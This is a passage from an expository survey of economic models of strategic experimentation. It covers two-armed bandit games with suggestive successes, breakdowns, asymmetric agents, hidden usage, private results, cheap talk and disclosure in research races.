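Patients sometimes recover on a useless drug, so a single cure rarely proves as much as the exponential model assumes. In their 2010 paper, Keller and Rady let the bad arm produce successes too, at a rate λ₀ that is lower than the good arm's rate λ₁. The belief still drifts downwards between successes, now by K(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p) per unit of time. A success multiplies the odds in favour of a good arm by λ₁/λ₀, which moves the belief to

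j(p) = λ₁p / (λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)).

In one of their numerical examples, the safe arm pays 1.5 per unit of time and each success on the risky arm pays 2 on average. A good risky arm produces 1.5 successes per unit of time and a bad one 0.5, so a success triples the odds that the arm is good. The discount rate is 1. A lone agent stops using the risky arm when its belief that the arm is good falls to 0.162. If a last trial then succeeds, the belief jumps to 0.37. This is well above the myopic cut-off of 0.25, so in a group everyone would return to the risky arm. The arm is still more likely to be bad than good, however, and the agent whose success brought the others back can learn from their results.

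Both conditions for the encouragement effect now hold, so it returns in every Markov perfect equilibrium. Keller and Rady prove this by contradiction. Suppose all agents stopped experimenting at the lone agent's cut-off. A trial there would reduce each agent's current payoff by as much as it would a lone agent's, so for nobody to want to continue, a success must be worth no more to them than to a lone agent. But after a success the others would start experimenting too, and their free information would make the success worth more to each agent than to a lone agent, so someone would want to continue. This argument fails in the exponential model because every agent earns g after a success, whether or not there are other agents.

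The proof doesn't establish the size of the effect, but it is small in the numerical example. Solving the equations for the symmetric equilibrium with two agents shows that they stop experimenting at a belief of about 0.159, compared with 0.162 for a lone agent and 0.128 for a planner, so encouragement closes less than a tenth of the gap between the lone agent and the planner.

Much of the rest carries over. The agents still cannot all use simple cut-offs, and in the symmetric equilibrium the belief still never reaches the point where experimentation would end. Taking turns still raises the average payoff, and here it can make every agent better off at all beliefs where anyone experiments, without the endless switching. The agent with the last turn stops at a lower belief than the agents in the symmetric equilibrium. Just above the belief at which the agents in the symmetric equilibrium would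 stop, they experiment very little and gain almost nothing over the safe payoff, while agents who take turns still benefit from the risky arm.

The agents can also move the stopping point by choosing who benefits most after a success. The last experimenter keeps going for longer if it expects to free-ride more once the belief has jumped. The other agent then expects to gain less from a success, so it joins in only at higher beliefs. In Keller and Rady's calculations, the upper cut-offs moved about five times as far as the stopping point, so the agents searched slightly longer when pessimistic but more slowly when optimistic. They conjecture that for this reason no single equilibrium is best at every belief. In the exponential model with two agents and finitely many swaps, by contrast, some equilibria are best at every belief and the symmetric one is always the worst.

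### When one agent is better at experimenting

The agents so far have been equally good at experimenting, which is one reason they have to swap roles. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) return to conclusive successes and let two agents differ in how quickly a good arm produces a success for them. Their example is oil firms on neighbouring patches, where one firm may be a multinational with better drilling technology.

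In every Markov perfect equilibrium, the stronger agent is the last to experiment, and it stops at the same belief as it would alone. The total amount of experimentation is again the same in all these equilibria if each agent's effort is weighted by its success rate, as Das and colleagues do, so that an hour of the stronger agent's effort counts for more than an hour of the weaker agent's.

If the gap in ability is large enough, both agents can use simple cut-offs. The weaker agent quits first and free-rides, and the stronger one carries on alone. When the agents are equal, this fails because the pioneer wants a free ride as soon as its partner rejoins. But a weak partner produces results slowly, so waiting for them is less attractive, and a sufficiently strong agent prefers to keep working.

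The gap between the agents' success rates need not be large for a cut-off equilibrium to exist. In one example, the safe arm pays 1, a success pays 2 on average, the discount rate is 1.2, and the two agents' success rates on a good arm are 1 and 0.9. The weaker agent quits at a belief of 0.49 and the stronger one at 0.35. Both stop too early, since a planner would keep them working until 0.41 and 0.29, respectively. In another example, the discount rate is 1.9 and the weaker agent's success rate is only 1.5% lower than the stronger one's, and the cut-off equilibrium no longer exists. A similar equilibrium does exist, but the stronger agent pauses between beliefs of 0.474 and 0.464 while the weaker one works alone.

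Das and colleagues show that the cut-off equilibrium, where it exists, gives the two agents a higher joint payoff than any other Markov perfect equilibrium. In it, the more productive agent does all the experimenting that is done alone, and the range of beliefs at which both agents experiment is as wide as it can be. This qualifies the case for taking turns. More frequent swaps speed up learning when the agents are equal, but when they are unequal, each swap also shifts some of the solo experimenting to the slower agent.

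Other equilibria with swaps still exist, and in some of them the weaker agent does more than it would on its own. In the example with a success rate of 0.9, it would stop at a belief a little above 0.4 if it were alone, but in one equilibrium it works as the only pioneer down to 0.39 because the stronger agent then takes over. Das and colleagues call this an encouragement effect, but the mechanism differs from the one in the Brownian model, where an agent hopes that its success will bring others back. Here the weaker agent's failure brings on the stronger agent's turn. The extra work doesn't add to the total, because the stronger agent's stopping point doesn't change.

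Das and colleagues use the cut-off equilibrium to predict that small local oil firms in developing countries should more often wait until a multinational has struck oil, even when the prospects were only moderately uncertain to begin with. They argue that the technological gap between multinationals and local firms is probably wider in these countries. They present no data and leave the prediction to be tested.

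The agents may also differ in what they give up by experimenting. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2024) studies two agents, one of whom has a better safe arm. Both can again use simple cut-offs in equilibrium if and only if the difference is large enough, and the agent with the better safe arm then experiments less. Das and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why new technologies so often come from start-ups. A company with a profitable established product loses more income during a trial than a newcomer does, and it can watch the newcomer's results while it waits.

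## Learning from failures in the breakdown model

Keller and Rady replaced the successes in the exponential model with failures. Agents therefore grow more confident in the risky arm until a failure occurs, rather than more pessimistic until a success occurs. The relevant belief is now q, the probability that the risky arm is bad.

A good risky arm never fails. A bad one fails at random moments, at rate λ if an agent gives it the whole resource. Each failure costs h on average, and this cost falls only on the arm's user, who survives the failure. The safe arm costs s per unit of time, which is more than the zero cost of a good risky arm but less than the average cost of a bad one, λh. All agents see all usage and all failures, and each tries to minimize its own expected discounted costs.

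The first failure proves that the arm is bad, and everyone returns to the safe arm for good. Until then, q falls by the same rule as p did in the exponential model:

dq = −Kλq(1 − q)dt.

Agents who have started therefore have no reason to stop until something breaks.

The examples below use r = λ = h = 1 and s = 1/2. With these values, a bad arm costs twice as much as the safe one, and a myopic agent would use the risky arm only when q is below 1/2. If the agents discount at 5% a year, one unit of time is twenty years, which is also the average time to a bad arm's first failure. If an agent starts with q = 2/3 and sees no failure in the first twenty years, q falls to 0.42.

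### How much risk a planner would accept

Suppose N agents all use the risky arm until the first failure and then switch to the safe arm forever. If the arm is good, this costs them nothing. If it is bad, the first failure comes at rate Nλ, and discounting multiplies the costs that follow by Nλ/(r + Nλ) on average. One agent then pays h, which is equivalent to a steady cost of rh, or rh/N per member of the group. From that moment each agent also pays s. The expected cost per agent is therefore

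q × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + s).

A planner starts if this is less than s, the cost of never trying. Solving for q gives the planner's threshold,

q*_N = (r + Nλ)s / ((rh + Ns)λ).

A lone agent starts experimenting when q is at most 0.667, a planner for two agents when it is at most 0.75, and a planner for ten when it is at most 0.917. The threshold approaches 1 as the group grows because everyone drops a bad arm after its first failure, however many agents are trying it. A larger group spreads the loss from that failure over more agents and learns sooner that the arm is bad.

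### Starting without a planner

At q = 0.65, a planner would have two agents use the risky arm fully, at an expected cost of 0.433 each. If both followed this plan, a unit of effort would cost its user an extra c(q) = λhq − s = 0.15 and bring each of them information worth 0.108. Either would therefore prefer to stay on the safe arm and watch the other. The two figures meet at q = 0.6, where both are 0.1. In general, all N agents use the risky arm fully in equilibrium when q is at most

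q†_N = (r + Nλ)s / ((rh + s + (N − 1)λh)λ).

Below this belief, every Markov perfect equilibrium coincides with the planner's solution. When q is between 0.5 and 0.6, the agents still give up some payoff to learn, but none of them free-rides.

Keller and Rady find exactly one symmetric equilibrium above q†_N. Each agent divides its resource between the arms, putting less on the risky arm the higher q is. Above a certain value of q, no agent starts using the risky arm. The table gives the thresholds for the running example.

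| Number of agents | Planner starts at q up to | Agents start at q up to | All use the risky arm fully at q up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.524 |

With two agents, each puts 8% of its resource on the risky arm at q = 0.7, 42% at 0.65 and all of it at 0.6. If nothing fails, q takes about fifteen years to fall from 0.7 to 0.6. A planner would have both agents use the risky arm fully from the start, and q would then reach 0.6 in less than four and a half years.

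The delay eventually ends, but if no agent starts using the risky arm, none ever will. At q = 0.73, a planner would have two agents try it, but in the symmetric equilibrium neither does, so they learn nothing and q stays at 0.73 forever. Agents in this model may therefore never try a good arm, but they never abandon one after starting. In the exponential model, agents sometimes abandon a good arm because it was slow to succeed.

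### Why a second agent makes the first one bolder

Conclusive failures, unlike conclusive successes, create an encouragement effect. Two agents start experimenting at values of q up to 0.716, while a lone agent does so only up to 0.667.

At q = 0.7, a lone agent doesn't start using the risky arm, because using it until it fails has an expected cost of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm. With two agents, a period without failures lowers q for both, and both then use the risky arm more. Once they use it equally, the first failure is equally likely to hit either agent, and both learn the same from it. The chance of learning from a failure that the other agent bears lowers the expected cost of the symmetric equilibrium to 0.484.

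A period without failures encourages the other agents to experiment but, unlike a conclusive success, does not prove that the risky option is good, so their later trials are still useful. Keller and Rady describe the absence of a failure as inconclusive good news, which makes it similar to the suggestive successes in their earlier model.

They infer that, rivalry aside, the chance to learn from each other would lead aircraft makers to try a new battery sooner. This is true at values of q where a single maker would not start, but not at every lower value. When q is between about 0.64 and 0.667, a lone agent would use the risky arm fully, while two agents together put less than one unit of effort into it. Adding a second agent widens the range of risks at which someone is willing to start, but slows learning over part of the range where a lone agent would have started anyway.

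Adding more agents raises the starting belief, but never above 0.76 in this example. Two agents close nearly three fifths of the gap between the lone agent's threshold and the planner's, while ten agents close a third of a much wider gap.

The encouragement effect also depends on an agent's own trial being large enough to change what the others do. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, study a population so large that no single choice matters, and the effect disappears. Each consumer gets occasional chances to adopt something irreversible, such as laser eye surgery, and everyone hears of serious complications. If consumers are patient, not too optimistic at first and can learn enough from one another, then for a period only some of those who get the chance adopt, while the rest wait to see how the adopters fare.

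Frick and Ishii show that in such cases, making it easier to learn from others leaves consumers no better off on average, because the waiting period lengthens just enough to cancel the gain. If consumers differ, better information can harm some of them without helping any. In the model with a few large agents, by contrast, more informative trials make the agents more willing to start when the risk is high.

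### The kink at the threshold and the harmful free signal

A lone agent's expected cost rises linearly in q, with a slope of 0.75, up to the threshold q = 2/3 and then stays flat at 0.5, so its graph has a kink there. In the exponential model, the corresponding graph meets the safe payoff smoothly, with zero slope.

The reason is that silence has opposite effects in the two models. In the breakdown model, a short trial is worthless when q is just above 2/3, because the agent returns to the safe arm even if there is no failure, as q is still too high to continue. But exactly at 2/3, the agent is willing to accept an extra cost of 1/6 per unit of time for a trial, so the value of a trial must jump from 0 to 1/6. A failure would leave the agent with a cost of 0.5, the same as its expected cost at the threshold, so the whole value comes from the gradual fall in q during a quiet spell. That fall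 has value only if the expected cost falls too, so the graph must already be sloping at 2/3. There, q falls at a rate of q(1 − q) = 2/9 and the slope is 0.75, which gives a value of 2/9 × 0.75 = 1/6.

In the exponential model, the chance of a success makes the last trial worthwhile, and the agent gains nothing from the slow decline in its belief, so the slope can be zero. Economists often locate a stopping point by smooth pasting, which requires the two parts of the graph to meet without a kink. In this example, that condition could hold only at q = 0.5, the myopic cut-off, where the agent places no value on learning. Keller and Rady require only that the graph have no jump.

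Free information can also harm agents in the symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two agents are at q = 0.65, and a free public signal will move them to 0.60 or 0.70 with equal probability. The signal raises each agent's expected cost from 0.4376 to 0.4419, the average of 0.4000 at q = 0.60 and 0.4837 at q = 0.70, an increase of about 1%. A lone agent would benefit from the same signal, which would cut its expected cost from 0.4875 to 0.475.

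The loss comes from how the other agent responds to the signal. In this range, each unit of the other's effort is worth c(q) to an agent, which is 0.1 at q = 0.60, 0.15 at 0.65 and 0.2 at 0.70. The other agent moves to full effort after good news, when its effort is worth least, and cuts its effort to 8% after bad news, when its effort is worth most. The average benefit from the other's effort is 0.058 with the signal and 0.062 without it.

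Keller and Rady conclude that agents who intend to play this equilibrium would turn the signal down. The result applies only to signals that keep q within the range where the agents divide their resource. An actual trial can move q outside that range, because a failure moves it to 1. Seeing someone else's trial always lowers an agent's expected costs. In the symmetric equilibrium with conclusive successes, by contrast, no signal does harm, even a small one.

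### Taking turns

When successes are conclusive, agents who take turns do better on average than agents who all experiment a little. When agents learn from failures instead, which approach does better depends on their belief.

If two agents take turns, one of them uses the risky arm when q is between 0.6 and 0.737, and both use it below 0.6. Taking turns therefore starts experimentation at higher risks than the symmetric equilibrium. It also has the lower average cost at q = 0.7, 0.476 compared with 0.484, but at q = 0.65 the symmetric equilibrium has the lower average cost, 0.438 compared with 0.441. Just above 0.6, two agents who divide their resource put in almost two units of effort between them, compared with only one for agents who take turns.

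In the most unequal arrangement, agent A experiments alone as q falls from 0.737 to 0.699, the range where trials are riskiest. B then experiments alone until q reaches 0.6, and below that both use the risky arm. At q = 0.72, A is better off than B, even though B watches while A takes these risks. A's expected cost is 0.479 and B's is 0.5, the same as if nobody ever tried the risky arm.

B gains nothing because A's trials only make B's turn come sooner. If A has a failure, B stays on the safe arm. If A has none, B must start experimenting at q = 0.699, where it is only just willing to do so. A, however, can later free-ride while B brings q down to 0.6. In the exponential model, by contrast, the agent who bears the most expensive stretch does worse.

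With three or more agents, the highest q at which anyone starts also depends on how they share the work. Swapping roles more often raises it, but it stays below the planner's threshold by a definite margin. In the exponential model, agents can come close to the planner's cut-off by taking infinitely many, ever shorter turns, but doing so here would not widen the range of beliefs.

### When good arms sometimes fail too

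Most good machines break down occasionally, so one failure seldom proves that a machine is bad. Keller and Rady therefore also study the case where a good arm fails at a positive rate λ₀, lower than the bad arm's rate λ₁. A failure then multiplies the odds that the arm is bad by λ₁/λ₀, just as a suggestive success multiplied the odds that it was good. The agents may keep using the arm after a failure.

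Suppose a good arm fails a tenth as often as a bad one and the other numbers stay the same. A lone agent with q at 0.05 raises it to 0.34 after a failure. The myopic cut-off is now 0.44, so the risky arm still has the lower expected cost even in the short run, and the agent keeps using it. If the failure comes earlier, when q is 0.2, it rises to 0.71 and the agent stops using the arm. The agent then learns nothing more about the arm, so it never returns to it. Agents can now abandon a good arm after an unlucky failure, as well as fail to try one.

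The planner's threshold no longer has a simple formula, but the main results still hold. There is still one symmetric equilibrium, with full use at low risks, divided use in the middle and no use above a threshold that lies between the lone agent's and the planner's. The kink also remains, and a small free signal can still do harm if good arms fail rarely enough. Asymmetric equilibria become much harder to construct, because a failure can return the agents from a lower belief to a higher one, so unequal costs at the higher belief also affect incentives at the lower one.

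The size of a failure carries no information in this model. Keller and Rady allow size to be informative in their later work without discounting. In one of their examples, moderate gains and losses suggest a good arm, while large gains and losses suggest a bad one.

### When failures are public but usage is hidden

*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) keeps the payoffs of the breakdown model with conclusive failures, but assumes that agents see one another's failures and not one another's usage. The paper gives the example of tax evaders who don't know how good the authorities are at detection. Each can hear that another has been caught, but not how many are evading tax undetected. In other cases usage is public too. When a battery catches fire on an airliner, for example, the fire becomes public, and so do the number of aircraft in service and the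 hours they have flown.

When usage is hidden, an absence of failures could mean that the arm is good or that nobody else has been using it. This removes the encouragement effect, because an agent that starts cannot make the others more confident by avoiding failure. When q is above 0.667, the lone agent's threshold, nobody starts in the symmetric equilibrium. At 0.6 and below, two agents both start at once, as they do when usage is visible.

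Between these two beliefs, the agents have no reliable way to coordinate. Suppose q is initially 0.65 and an agent knows when the other will start. If the other will start within about 31 years, the agent does best to start 4.3 years after the other, when the other's use without a breakdown has lowered q to 0.6. If the other will start later than that, the wait is too long to be worthwhile, and the agent does best to start today. No pair of fixed starting dates suits both agents. If one starts today, the other does best to start 4.3 years later, but then the first would do better to let the other go first and start 8.5 years from now.

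The agents therefore choose their starting dates at random. At q = 0.65, each of two agents starts immediately with probability 8%, waits 25 years with probability 54%, and otherwise starts on a date in between. If a failure occurs at any point, the waiting ends and everyone uses the safe arm.

Unlike when usage is visible, agents can't replace the random date with steady partial use. An agent that uses the risky arm a little more than planned, and has no failure, becomes more confident than it expected and then wants to use the arm fully. An agent that isn't yet confident prefers to postpone all its use. Bonatti and Hörner show that in every best reply, the agent uses only the safe arm before some date and only the risky arm after it.

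As a result, agents that began with the same belief and have seen the same public record come to disagree, and neither knows what the other believes. Suppose 25 years pass without a failure. An agent that has waited throughout puts q at 0.6, because the lack of failures may only mean that the other agent was waiting too. An agent that started on the first day puts q at 0.3, because it knows that its own arm has run for 25 years without failing.

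The agents lose a lot compared with what they could gain from learning together. The table gives each agent's expected cost at a starting belief of 0.65. Using only the safe arm would give a cost of 0.5.

| Number of agents | Usage hidden | Usage visible | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.383 | 0.355 |

When usage is hidden, ten agents do no better than two. Each additional agent makes the others wait longer, which cancels the benefit of the extra trials. When usage is visible, a larger group does better, and two agents get within about 1% of the planner's cost.

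Making effort visible helps because it restores the encouragement effect. When agents see another use the risky arm without a failure, they become more confident and use it more. With conclusive successes, visibility has the opposite effect, because seeing effort without a success discourages the others. Bonatti and Hörner point out that if effort were hidden in the exponential model, the agents would all use the risky arm fully until they reached the lone agent's cut-off. Total effort would be the same as in the symmetric equilibrium with visible effort, but without the endless delay.

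Some of the loss from hidden usage comes from bad timing rather than too little experimentation. Bonatti and Hörner find that two agents would gain if an intermediary privately advised each when to start and moved their start dates slightly closer together. They also report that a suitable insurance scheme, in which the group partly compensates whoever has a failure, would achieve the planner's outcome whether or not usage is visible.

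As evidence for their model, Bonatti and Hörner cite studies that found large differences in how quickly American states took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers (a class of heart drugs). This is weak support, because differences in soil, income or medical training could produce the same pattern as random starting dates. Their suggestion about what regulators publish is more useful. In their model, a hospital that sees only the failures cannot tell a safe device from one that few others have tried. They describe the US Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying individual medical devices as providing information on both how widely hospitals use a device and how patients fare.

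## Private results, concealment and disclosure

Heidhues, Rady and Strack consider agents who observe one another's trials but not the results. In their example, two people with the same tastes eat at a restaurant with a new dish on its menu, and each sees what the other orders but not whether it was good. Bonatti and Hörner's tax evaders are in the reverse position, since they hear of failures but not of usage. A diner who has tried the dish could tell the other about it, so it matters whether she has a reason to tell the truth.

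### Agents who can talk

Heidhues and colleagues study a discrete-time version of the exponential model in which each agent's results are private and the agents can exchange messages before every round. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and nobody can verify them.

An agent that has had a success knows that the risky arm is good and will use it forever, whatever the other does. It gains nothing by misleading the other, so it may as well report the success. An agent without a success might want to claim one to make the other experiment more. But if the other believes the claim, it will use the risky arm forever, whatever its own results, so the liar can no longer learn anything by watching it. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and agents with private results can achieve anything that agents with public results can.

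They can do better still by agreeing to report late. Take the running example (a safe payoff of 50, a good risky arm worth 100 and r = λ), with very short rounds and two agents who start at a belief of 3/4. Without a success, a planner would have both use the risky arm for 22 years, until their combined failures had lowered the belief to 1/4. If results were public, the agents would stop at 1/3. Suppose instead that they share their results only after 22 years. Until then, each agent learns only from its own failures, which lower its belief to the myopic cut-off of 1/2 just as the 22 years end, so neither wants to pause earlier. If both then report failure, the belief drops to 1/4 and they stop. They abandon a good arm with probability 1/9, the same as under the planner, compared with 1/6 when results are public.

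The delay doesn't make the agents worse off, because the planner would have kept both agents on the risky arm for those 22 years whatever they found. With ten agents, the same scheme works from a starting belief of about 0.57. Ten agents reach the planner's stopping point sooner, before each agent's own failures have discouraged it much.

For lower starting beliefs, Heidhues and colleagues need a threat. If an agent pauses early, the other concludes that it has already had a success, and uses the risky arm from then on without reporting anything. The agent that paused then learns nothing more from its partner, so it does better not to pause. With short enough rounds, this threat supports the planner's solution from any belief above 1/4. Heidhues and colleagues concede that the inference is somewhat unusual, since a successful agent has no reason to pause. The scheme that starts at 3/4 doesn't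 depend on this inference and works even if agents assume the worst about anyone who pauses.

Renault and colleagues also object that, in these equilibria, an agent that has heard another announce a success keeps believing it even if the announcer goes back to the safe arm, which no successful agent would do.

In a later version of their paper, Heidhues and colleagues show that yes-or-no messages are enough if the chance of success in each round is not too high. The agents don't need to prove their successes. But a successful agent is honest only because it has no stake in what the other believes, so this argument would fail if the two were even slightly rivals.

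### Agents who can only watch

Even without messages, a successful agent eventually reveals its success by continuing to use the risky arm when an unsuccessful one would stop. An unsuccessful agent can therefore bluff by continuing too. Renault and colleagues study this kind of bluff with two agents who take turns choosing an arm. They work in discrete time because agents who could switch arms arbitrarily fast could use the switches to send coded messages.

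Suppose each trial of the risky arm costs 1. A good risky arm pays a prize of 10 with probability λ = 0.2 per trial, and a bad one never pays. The safe arm costs and pays nothing. Each agent has one turn per period, discounts payoffs by a factor of δ = 0.9 per period, and starts with a belief of 1/2 that the risky arm is good. A good arm yields g = 1 per turn on average, net of the trial's cost.

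If results are public, the search ends after five failures, which bring the belief to 0.247, just below the lone agent's cut-off of 0.263. A planner would stop after seven failures, when the belief is 0.173.

Suppose that results are private and both agents expect the search to end after five failures. One agent has just used the safe arm, which shows that it has had no success. The second agent has had none either, so its belief is also 0.247, and it is supposed to stop too. If it uses the risky arm instead, its partner will think that it has succeeded and will try the risky arm again. This extra trial lowers the second agent's immediate expected payoff by 0.51, after allowing for the prize it might win at once. The chance of discovering a good arm by its own trial is worth 0.44, which is not enough to justify the trial. The chance that its partner's trial will succeed if its own fails is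 worth another 0.32. The total gain of 0.76 exceeds the loss, so the second agent would bluff, and the search can't end after five failures.

The bluff stops paying at what Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off, the belief at which

c − pλm = pλ × δg/(1 − δ) + p(1 − λ)λ × δ²g/(1 − δ),

where c is the cost of a trial and m is the prize. On the right are the values of the agent's own trial and of the partner's. The second carries an extra factor δ because the agent learns of its partner's success only one period later, by seeing the partner continue. The solution here is p = 0.196, which the agents pass at the seventh failure.

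Unlike in the Brownian model, the encouragement effect here comes from hiding bad news rather than from the hope of finding good news.

The agents can also experiment too much. Renault and colleagues prove that no agent experiments once its belief is below the encouragement cut-off. In this example, however, an agent that learns nothing from its partner reaches that cut-off only after seven failures of its own. If both agents continue for seven turns whatever their results, neither can infer the other's results from its behaviour, and together they run fourteen trials. A pure equilibrium (one in which the agents never randomise) must therefore have between seven and fourteen trials here when the arm is bad.

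| | Failures that end the search | Chance of giving up on a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| Public results | 5 | 0.33 |
| Planner | 7 | 0.21 |
| Private results, pure equilibria | 7 to 14 | 0.21 to 0.04 |

Keeping results private can eliminate the shortage of experimentation but leave the agents jointly worse off than if results were public. With these numbers, their joint value is about 5.3 under the planner and 5.0 with public results, but only about 4.4 in the extreme case where they run fourteen trials with private results.

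*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) puts the number of trials in any pure equilibrium between two fewer than the efficient number and twice the efficient number. The 2025 version had the efficient number itself as the lower bound, a small difference when agents are patient and the efficient number is large. For some parameter values, an equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the upper bound.

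These limits assume that an agent interprets a switch back to the safe arm as a sign of failure. Without this assumption, Renault and colleagues find equilibria with about 2.3 times the efficient number of trials.

A more serious limitation is that there may be no pure equilibrium. With the numbers above, none exists for starting beliefs between 0.234 and 0.291. At a starting belief of 1/2, the most natural candidate, in which each agent experiments whenever its belief is above 0.196, is not an equilibrium either. The agent that moves second would rather wait than run a seventh trial, because its partner's next move is about to reveal how the partner's seven trials went. Renault and colleagues do not show that any other pure equilibrium exists at that starting belief. When agents are very patient and start just above the lone agent's cut-off, a pure equilibrium exists only if a good arm succeeds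 at almost every trial.

If the agents randomise, the guaranteed minimum is the same as the number with public results, here five. This minimum holds in every Nash equilibrium, because an agent that can't rule out a success by its partner is never more pessimistic than one that has seen all the failures. The search also always ends if the arm is bad, because if both agents kept going regardless, their persistence would no longer be evidence of success, and their own failures would eventually lead them to stop.

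### When one agent starts with better information

An agent may also have private information before the first trial. A specialist may know more than a general practitioner about how well a new drug is likely to work, even if both later see every patient's outcome. In Dong's (2016) *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, one of two agents receives a private, imperfect signal at the start, but all trials and results are public, as in the exponential model.

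The other agent can now learn about the signal from the informed agent's effort. Suppose the informed agent believes that the arm is good with probability 0.8 after a favourable signal and 0.2 after an unfavourable one. The other agent thinks both signals are equally likely, so its belief is 0.5. They then experiment for a while without success. A good arm would produce no success in that time with probability 2/3. If the informed agent would have continued after either signal, the other's belief falls to 0.4. But if an informed agent with an unfavourable signal would have given up by now with probability 3/4, the other's belief rises to 0.59 despite the failures, because the informed agent is still experimenting.

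Dong constructs an equilibrium in which the pessimistic informed agent chooses at random between giving up and imitating an optimistic one. The longer it imitates, the more likely it seems to be an optimist, and the harder the other agent works. Further trials become worth less to the pessimist as failures accumulate, so it will keep imitating only if the other agent's effort keeps rising. The imitation can last until the pessimist's belief has fallen to the point where a planner would stop. In the exponential model with equally informed agents, no Markov perfect equilibrium has one agent maintaining its effort while the other increases its own after a run of failures.

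The equilibrium exists if the signal is accurate enough and the pessimistic type is common enough. If the signal is accurate, a planner who wanted to maximise the agents' total payoff would show it to only one of them. The pessimist and the uninformed agent gain from encouraging each other. Only the optimist loses, because the other agent works less than it would if it knew the signal was favourable, though an optimist with an accurate signal has little to learn from the other's trials. The uninformed agent would even turn down a free look at the signal. If it learned that the signal was unfavourable, it would stop working, and the informed agent would then stop too.

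Dong cites studies of farmers in Mozambique and Ghana that found experienced farmers responded less to their neighbours' choices or results than inexperienced ones did. She acknowledges that farmers who never look ahead would behave the same way if the experienced ones had better information. She also predicts that experienced farmers will respond less to bad news when their neighbours are inexperienced, since only then do they have someone to impress. Testing this would better separate the two explanations, but she has no data on it.

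### Dead ends in a race

Unlike these agents, who would not mind if the others succeeded, an agent in a race may prefer its rivals to go on making a mistake that it has already discovered. Andrew Wiles kept his work on Fermat's Last Theorem secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. Timothy Gowers, by contrast, invited mathematicians to work on an open problem together on his blog, where everyone could see which ideas had failed and nobody had to repeat them. In 37 days, 27 of them solved a more general version of the problem.

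*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013; journal version 2016) contrasts these two cases and models the secretive one. Two firms begin on a risky line of research, where each eventually gets either a valuable discovery or proof that the line is a dead end. They can also switch to a safe line, which is worth less but is certain to lead to a discovery eventually. On either line, only the first firm to make the discovery earns anything. Discoveries are public because firms patent them, but neither firm can see which line its rival is working on or whether the rival has hit a dead end. A firm that leaves a line can't return to it.

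A planner would keep both firms on the risky line until one of them had an outcome, then announce it and move both to the safe line. A firm acting for itself has no reason to announce a dead end. If it moves to the safe line without disclosing the result, it has that line to itself for as long as its rival stays on the risky one. The rival, unaware of the result, repeats work that has already failed, which Akcigit and Liu call the dead-end inefficiency.

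The second kind of waste comes from what silence does to the rival's belief. In this model a bad line produces an outcome as quickly as a good one, so if firms announced everything, a lack of news would mean nothing. But a firm that knows its rivals hide dead ends sees silence as a bad sign. Suppose the rival gets outcomes at rate λ and has announced nothing by time t. If the line is good, the rival has had no outcome, which has probability e^(−λt). If the line is bad, it may also have found the dead end and then not yet made a discovery on the safe line, which raises the probability of silence to e^(−λt)(1 + λt). Starting from a belief μ that the line is good, Bayes' rule gives

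μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt).

Each firm's belief that the risky line is viable falls over time, and falls faster if its rival is more productive. The less productive firm therefore moves to the safe line first, possibly before either firm has found anything wrong with the risky one. Akcigit and Liu call this early switching. Until that date, a patent on the safe line reveals that the firm found a problem with the risky line, because it would not otherwise have left. After that date, the stronger firm can no longer infer this from the weaker firm's patent.

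They illustrate the model with drug development, using figures from an industry report. A risky drug is worth $1.4 billion, a safe one $87 million, and one firm works two and a half times as fast as the other. Both firms start out believing the risky line has about a 17% chance of being viable. After 36 months without news, the slower firm has lowered its estimate to about 6% and switches to the safe line. It switches this way, without having reached an outcome, in almost 12% of the simulated races. The firms spend $499 million on risky research for every successful risky drug, while a planner would spend $382 million.

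The loss is about 12% of the value that the planner would achieve, and nearly all of it comes from repeated dead ends. It is almost as large when a discovery on the safe line is worth only $1 more than the research costs. Akcigit and Liu find this striking, but it is not very robust. The firm keeps quiet to protect an advantage worth less than a dollar, so almost any reason to speak, such as scientific credit or a friend at the other firm, would outweigh that. When the safe line is more valuable, the incentive to conceal is stronger and the result is more convincing. The dollar figures come from a simple calibration with two firms and two lines of research, and are not an estimate of what the drug industry wastes.

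The proposed remedy relies on the fact that a small payment is enough to induce disclosure. Each firm deposits money with a mediator, and the first to prove that it has reached a dead end receives its rival's deposit. A mediator is necessary because a rival that already knows about the dead end has no reason to pay for the information. The payment must be large enough that a firm reports at once instead of first working alone on the safe line, and no firm can be better off leaving the scheme. If the safe line is worth $10 million more than its cost, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one are enough, and they recover $22 million. The weaker firm needs more because disclosure brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

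Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical. The mediator would have to know how productive the firms are and what each research line is worth, and firms would have to prove a failure with their data. It would presumably be easier for a company to prove that a compound is toxic than that a whole approach can never work.

### When secrecy makes rivals careful

The firms in Akcigit and Liu's model work at a fixed pace, so better information can only improve their choice of what to work on. If firms can also choose when to act, disclosure may make them hurry. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, study two players who receive independent signals about a risky project and compete to be the first to invest in it. The project has the same value for both.

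If signals are private, a player about to invest has to consider why its rival hasn't already invested. The rival may have seen bad news and quietly dropped out. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which winning a contest suggests that the prize is worth less than the winner thought. To guard against it, players gather more favourable evidence before they invest, and so invest later.

Whether openness is good depends on what the planner cares about. According to an earlier version of *Negative results in science*, competition to be first drives the expected profit from investing to zero whether signals are public or private, so firms gain nothing from openness. A planner who mainly wants to avoid bad projects would prefer secrecy, because it makes firms wait for better evidence. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that there is a case against forcing scientists to publish negative results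 when competition is severe. They would reduce the advantage of being first, and regulate transparency only once competition had become mild enough.

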